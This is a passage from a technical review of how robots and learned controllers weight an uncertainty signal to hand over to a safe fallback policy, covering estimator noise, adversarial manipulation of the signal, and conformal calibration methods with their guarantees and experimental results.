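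Small ensembles have the same problem. With two members, the variance estimate has a relative standard deviation of 1.41, and about a quarter of the time it is less than a tenth of the true variance. With five members, the relative standard deviation is 0.71.

This error can also persist in an ensemble, because the members stay the same after training. If two of them happen to make similar predictions on an icy surface, they will probably keep doing so for as long as the robot walks on it. An epinet can draw new random inputs at each step, so an estimate that is too low at one step may be too high at the next, and averaging over ten steps would reduce an error of 0.53 to about 0.17. An engineer could reuse the same eight random inputs to stop α from jumping, but the epinet's errors would then persist too.

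More samples reduce only this noise. If an epinet underestimates its uncertainty about a heavy load, it will still underestimate it after a thousand samples.

### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker who can influence a robot's sensors or surroundings could in principle keep the uncertainty signal low while the policy makes a mistake, so that the weight α stays near 1 and the fallback never takes over. The signal is the output of a network or a formula, and some harmful inputs may produce low values. The attacker has to cause a policy error and a low signal at the same time, which is harder than causing the error alone. This is easier if the policy and the signal depend on the same features, because an input that resembles a familiar one in those features affects both.

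An attacker can also raise the uncertainty signal so that the robot becomes slow and conservative. This is usually easier, because many kinds of strange input will raise the signal and the attacker does not need to cause a particular wrong action. A bright light aimed at a camera might be enough. A delivery robot that slows down may only deliver a parcel late, but a car that suddenly slows down in fast traffic can cause a crash. The robust behaviour may not be safe from attack either, since Shi and colleagues found small sequences of disturbances that made even robust walking controllers fail.

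Weights learned from past results are vulnerable in a different way, because an attacker who controls a forecast can keep it accurate for a long time and then corrupt it at a critical moment. The self-tuning rule is especially exposed because it reacts slowly after a long run of accurate forecasts.

Engineers can make such attacks harder by computing the signal from sensors the policy doesn't use, so that one corrupted input cannot control both. They can also combine several signals. If any one signal can trigger caution, an attacker will find it harder to keep α high but easier to force the robot to slow down. Requiring all the signals to agree before triggering caution has the opposite effect.

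## What can calibration guarantee about the weight?

Calibration here means setting the thresholds for the weight α on held-out data. The simplest version, a percentile threshold, guarantees only how often the controller will become cautious unnecessarily. GRAM's thresholds, for example, fix the false-alarm rate under conditions like those in training (in-distribution). They do not limit missed detections under conditions unlike those in training (out-of-distribution), because the calibration data include no such conditions.

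Even a useless signal would pass this calibration. Suppose the signal is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.9. The controller then raises false alarms on 10% of familiar steps, as intended, but detects only 10% of unfamiliar ones.

### From a percentile to a guarantee

Split conformal prediction gives a percentile of held-out errors an exact coverage probability, even when the number of held-out cases is limited. Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain why in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose a model predicts a robot's speed one step ahead, and an engineer records the size of its error in 99 held-out cases. To allow 10% of errors to exceed the threshold, the engineer sets it at the 90th smallest error, say 0.3 m/s. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking.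 It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and so of the true speed being within 0.3 m/s of the prediction. This also holds for a bad model, but the threshold will be larger.

For *n* held-out scores and a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer usually has only one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a version of the guarantee for a single set, based on the beta distribution that true coverage follows across calibration sets. With 99 scores, about 6% of calibration sets would give true coverage below 85%.

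The argument holds only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new scores is equally likely. Scores from steps of one walk are not exchangeable. If errors grow as the motors warm up, the latest step is more likely than the earlier ones to have a large error. Successive steps are also too similar to count as separate cases.

Binny and Dixit avoid this by taking one score from each trajectory, its largest error. The threshold from 99 walks then covers an entire new walk with 90% probability. Applying the same method to an uncertainty signal would limit false alarms to 10% of walks instead of 10% of steps. But the threshold would be higher, so the controller would miss more unfamiliar conditions.

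### Setting the threshold from failures

An engineer who has examples of failure can limit missed detections directly. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a learned policy that controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated local power grid. The fallback is a slower program that solves an optimisation problem for the current time step. Zhang collects critical held-out states, in which the learned policy does much worse than a reference policy, and sets the threshold at a low percentile of the uncertainty signal in those states. If the 10th percentile is 0.4, the fallback takes over at 0.4 or above, and the threshold misses 10% of the critical held-out states.

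| Tolerated share of misses | Episodes that used the fallback | Extra constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The extra cost is how much more the learned policy violated constraints than the reference policy did in critical states. The rule doesn't limit false alarms, so with a poor signal it would hand over control in almost every episode.

Zhang's signal, disagreement among the critics, tracked harm more closely than the alternatives did. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the correlation for every distance measure was slightly negative. The distance measures detected unfamiliar episodes almost as well as disagreement did, with AUROCs of 0.967–0.977 against 0.971–0.986. Even so, catching the same share of harmful states with a threshold on distance would probably have required many more handovers.

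Zhang uses an ordinary percentile, which fixes the share of misses only among the held-out states. The conformal argument could extend this guarantee to new states. With 99 critical states, an engineer would set the threshold at the 10th smallest signal, and a new critical state would have a 10% chance of falling below it. This would require future failures to be exchangeable with the collected ones. The failures Zhang collected came from simulated events such as surges in demand and drops in solar power, so a different kind of failure could still occur at low uncertainty.

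### When the weight changes the data

Changing the weight changes how the robot acts, so its new data differ from the data used for calibration. Suppose an engineer calibrates a threshold while a robot mostly uses its adaptive gait, then lowers the threshold to make the robot more cautious. The robot now spends more time in its robust gait, so its recent movements look different and the false-alarm rate no longer matches the calibrated one. Recalibrating on these movements shifts the threshold, which changes the robot's behaviour again.

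Binny and Dixit studied this problem with simulated vehicles that react to one another. A vehicle predicts where the others will go and uses conformal prediction to set an extra margin for errors. This margin changes the vehicle's path, the others respond, and the prediction errors change. The table shows how often a vehicle was outside the predicted region.

| Scenario | Target | Calibrated once | Recalibrated repeatedly | Recalibrated, predictor retrained |
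|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

A margin calibrated only once was far too wide with two vehicles, sometimes causing a deadlock, and far too narrow with three. Because the error can go either way, an engineer cannot correct for feedback simply by adding caution.

Repeated recalibration converges if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. Suppose a margin of *q* metres leads to a next margin of 1 + 0.5*q*. Starting from zero, the margins are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approach 2. With 1 + 1.5*q*, they are 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and grow without limit. In the three-vehicle scenario, the convergence was not stable, because the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued recalibrating without retraining the predictor. The table also uses an easier standard than the guarantee, because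 it counts single predictions while the guarantee covers whole trajectories.

Another remedy is to reweight the old data to match the new policy. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after an action. They used 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm, with calibration skewed towards small movements and testing towards large ones, which the model predicted less accurately. They kept the model fixed and aimed for 90% coverage.

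| Strength of the shift | Ordinary calibration | Reweighted calibration | Effective number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Each held-out score is weighted by a density ratio, which is how likely its state and action are under the new policy divided by how likely they were under the old one. Suppose 90 of 100 held-out movements are small and 10 are large, and the new policy reverses these shares. Each small movement then has a weight of 1/9 and each large one a weight of 9. The ten large movements carry 90% of the total weight, so the calibration is about as precise as one with 12 equally weighted scores. The last column of the table shows the same loss of precision.

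Reweighting requires overlap: the old data must include every kind of state and action that the new policy will produce. If the old policy never made large movements, the data contain no errors from such movements to reweight. The density ratios must also be known or learnable. For a single step from the same starting states, they are ratios of the two policies' action probabilities. Over longer periods, the new policy also reaches different states, so the ratios must account for that difference too.

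Mittal and Gupta learned the ratios with a classifier that distinguishes old from new data. With equal amounts of each, a classifier output of 75% "new" means a ratio of 3. They proved that errors in the ratios reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the intended distribution and the one implied by the estimated ratios. This distance was at most 0.9% in the experiment. Capping the ratios makes the calibration less noisy, but a cap of 5 raised the distance to 18.7% at the strongest shift, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

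The experiment was favourable to reweighting, because both distributions came from the same 192 movements and the classifier had the right form. More fundamentally, reweighting requires that the same state and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes as before. It can therefore correct for a change in α, but not for a heavy load or an icy floor that the policy's inputs do not reveal.

### Adjusting after each error

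Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, needs no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts a working error rate *e* after every outcome:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - \text{miss}_t),$$

where miss is 1 if the outcome was outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so misses must average about 10% in the long run.

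Gibbs and Candès proved that after *T* steps the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(e_1,\,1-e_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With these settings and *e*₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/*T*. At fifty steps a second, the share of misses could still be as high as 28% after 20 seconds. The bound falls to one percentage point after about six minutes. A larger γ shortens this time but makes the predicted ranges fluctuate more.

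The guarantee holds for any data because a prediction can always become wide enough to include every outcome. Actions have no equivalent, since no gait prevents every fall. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore add an assumption when they apply the same kind of update to decisions:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

Here λ sets how aggressive the decision is, and ℓ is the loss that followed, between 0 and 1. An engineer could limit λ to between 0 and 1 and use it as the weight α. Suppose the loss is 1 for a stumble and 0 otherwise, the target is 2% and η is 0.1. A stumble then lowers λ by 0.098, and each step without one raises it by 0.002, so λ takes 49 such steps to recover.

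The added assumption is that the decisions are eventually safe. If λ stays at or below some safe value for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps must be no higher than the target. Lekeufack and colleagues then prove that the average loss after *t* steps is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

If λ starts at 1, the safe value is 0 and *K* is 50, the bound is 0.02 + 60/*t*. It falls from 8% after 20 seconds to 2.1% after 20 minutes. A robot that has already begun to fall violates the assumption, as CHEQ's racing car did after a late handover.

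The update also has to be fast enough. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing an area with recorded pedestrian movements, where λ controlled how strongly it avoided people. The robot crossed faster than one using adaptive conformal inference, but it collided with people when η was too low.

Conformal policy learning calibrates a forecast and uses it to switch between two policies. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tests it in a highway simulator. A network forecasts how close other cars will come, and an online update adds a margin that grows after the forecast misses. A safe policy takes over from a fast one when the forecast plus the margin crosses a threshold. The table shows the average time before a collision, in runs of at most 40 seconds.

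| Speed range | Fast policy alone | Policy given the margin as an input | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s, as in training | 33.6 s | 32.2 s | 38.7 s |
| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s | 25.0 s | 37.8 s |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s | 20.1 s | 34.9 s |

The policy that received the margin did worse than the switch, probably because the margin was always small during training, so the policy never learned to respond to a large one. The switch also drove more slowly, at about 24–25 m/s compared with 29–36 m/s for the fast policy, which explains part of its advantage. But in a separate comparison at equal collision rates, this switch was faster than switches based on ensembles, dropout and other uncertainty estimates.

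Huang and colleagues also had a real four-legged robot slow down when its camera tracking was likely to fail. Adding the margin to the forecast reduced the tracking error and usually made the robot walk slightly slower, but they repeated each test only three times.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds over any sufficiently long window of time, not just the whole run. With their usual step size, the share of missed forecasts in a window of *W* decisions is at most ε + 11/*W*, where ε is the target share. For a 10% target and 100 decisions, that limit is 21%. The guarantee does not limit collisions, because an engineer chooses the switching threshold by hand and a car can crash after a correct forecast.

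### Choosing how far to move from a safe policy

An engineer might instead estimate the risk of several settings from past data and choose the most adaptive one that looks safe, but this introduces a bias. Suppose the engineer accepts only settings that break a safety limit in at most 10% of runs. If 20 settings each break it in 12% of runs, and the engineer estimates each rate from a separate set of 100 runs, at least one estimate will almost certainly be 10% or lower by chance. The engineer would then accept a setting that is too risky.

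Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice itself part of the calibration. They start with a policy known to be safe, π₀, and limit how far a better-optimised policy π may depart from it:

$$\pi_M(a\mid s) \propto \min\big(\pi(a\mid s),\; M\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\big).$$

Suppose the safe policy takes a long stride 10% of the time and a short step otherwise, while the optimised policy takes the long stride 80% of the time. With *M* = 2, both capped values are 20%, so the combined policy chooses each action half the time. With *M* = 8, it equals the optimised policy. The method mixes probabilities rather than actions, so it never causes a crash by averaging a left turn and a right turn.

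The program begins with a very small *M*, close to the safe policy, and raises it step by step. At each value it reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the new risk, adds an allowance for the worst possible next outcome, and stops before the total exceeds the tolerated risk. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\varepsilon + \max(\varepsilon,\, B-\varepsilon)\,\nu,$$

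where *B* is the largest possible loss and ν measures how much the chosen *M* changes when one calibration example changes. For ε = 0.1, *B* = 1 and ν = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The proof assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

This is the closest existing method to calibrating the weight, but *M* is fixed before deployment and does not react to an uncertainty signal. The method also requires contexts to remain similar to those in the calibration data. It can therefore limit how adaptive a robot is in familiar contexts, but it does not make the robot more cautious in unfamiliar ones. It also needs computable action probabilities, so it does not work with a controller that always outputs a single action. In a simulated search for useful molecular sequences without the limit, more than 80% of the proposals were eventually invalid. A moderate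 limit gave slightly better results than none, probably because the search wasted fewer tests.

A limit on expected risk can still allow bad individual deployments. An average risk of 5% could mean no violations in nine deployments and a 50% violation rate in the tenth. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) limit the probability that a policy's risk exceeds the tolerance, and aim to do so at every policy update. They estimate the most by which any candidate policy's risk could be underestimated, and add this margin to every candidate's risk estimate. If no candidate's adjusted estimate is within the tolerance, a known safe policy acts.

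Their guarantee is exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity. It also requires a finite set of candidates, and the method gives every action a positive probability. In tests on diagnosis, stock selection and question answering, the method stayed within its risk limits more reliably than the alternatives, but none of the tests involved a robot.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fallback that takes over where nearly optimal policies disagree. If deferring to it earns slightly more than a random choice, the combined policy's shortfall against the best policy considered shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases. The cases must be independent, as separate patients would be, so the result does not cover successive steps of a walk.

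### Single deployments and long-run averages

The guarantees differ in what they limit and over what period.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guaranteed quantity | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM's percentiles | Conditions stay familiar | Share of false alarms | Long-run average |
| Split conformal prediction | Exchangeable scores | Chance of exceeding the threshold | One new case, averaged over calibration sets |
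| Binny and Dixit | Exchangeable trajectories, feedback that dies out | Chance of exceeding the margin | One new trajectory, after convergence |
| Mittal and Gupta | Same dynamics, overlap, accurate ratios | Coverage of a one-step prediction | One new prediction |
| Zhang | Representative examples of failure | Share of critical states missed | Held-out states only |
| Gibbs and Candès | Outcomes become known | Share of missed predictions | Long-run average |
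| Lekeufack and colleagues | Eventually safe decisions, observed losses | Average loss | Long-run average |
| Huang and colleagues | Bounded errors, outcomes become known | Share of missed forecasts | Average over long windows |
| Prinster and colleagues | Safe policy, known action probabilities, stable contexts | Expected loss | One deployment, averaged over calibration sets |
| Guo and colleagues | Safe policy, finite candidates, stable contexts | Chance that the risk is too high | Each update, with unlimited data |
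| Sawarni and colleagues | Independent cases, overlap | Shortfall against the best policy | One learned policy, with high probability |

A guarantee about a long-run average is useful for a streaming service or a warehouse robot that can drop a parcel and continue, but it is little help if the first error destroys the robot.

A guarantee for a single deployment needs many trials when failures must be rare. With split conformal prediction, *n* trials can support an error rate no lower than 1/(*n* + 1). Fifteen trials, the number GRAM completed in its three hard conditions, could support a rate of about 6% at best. A rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 trials, all in conditions exchangeable with those the robot will meet.
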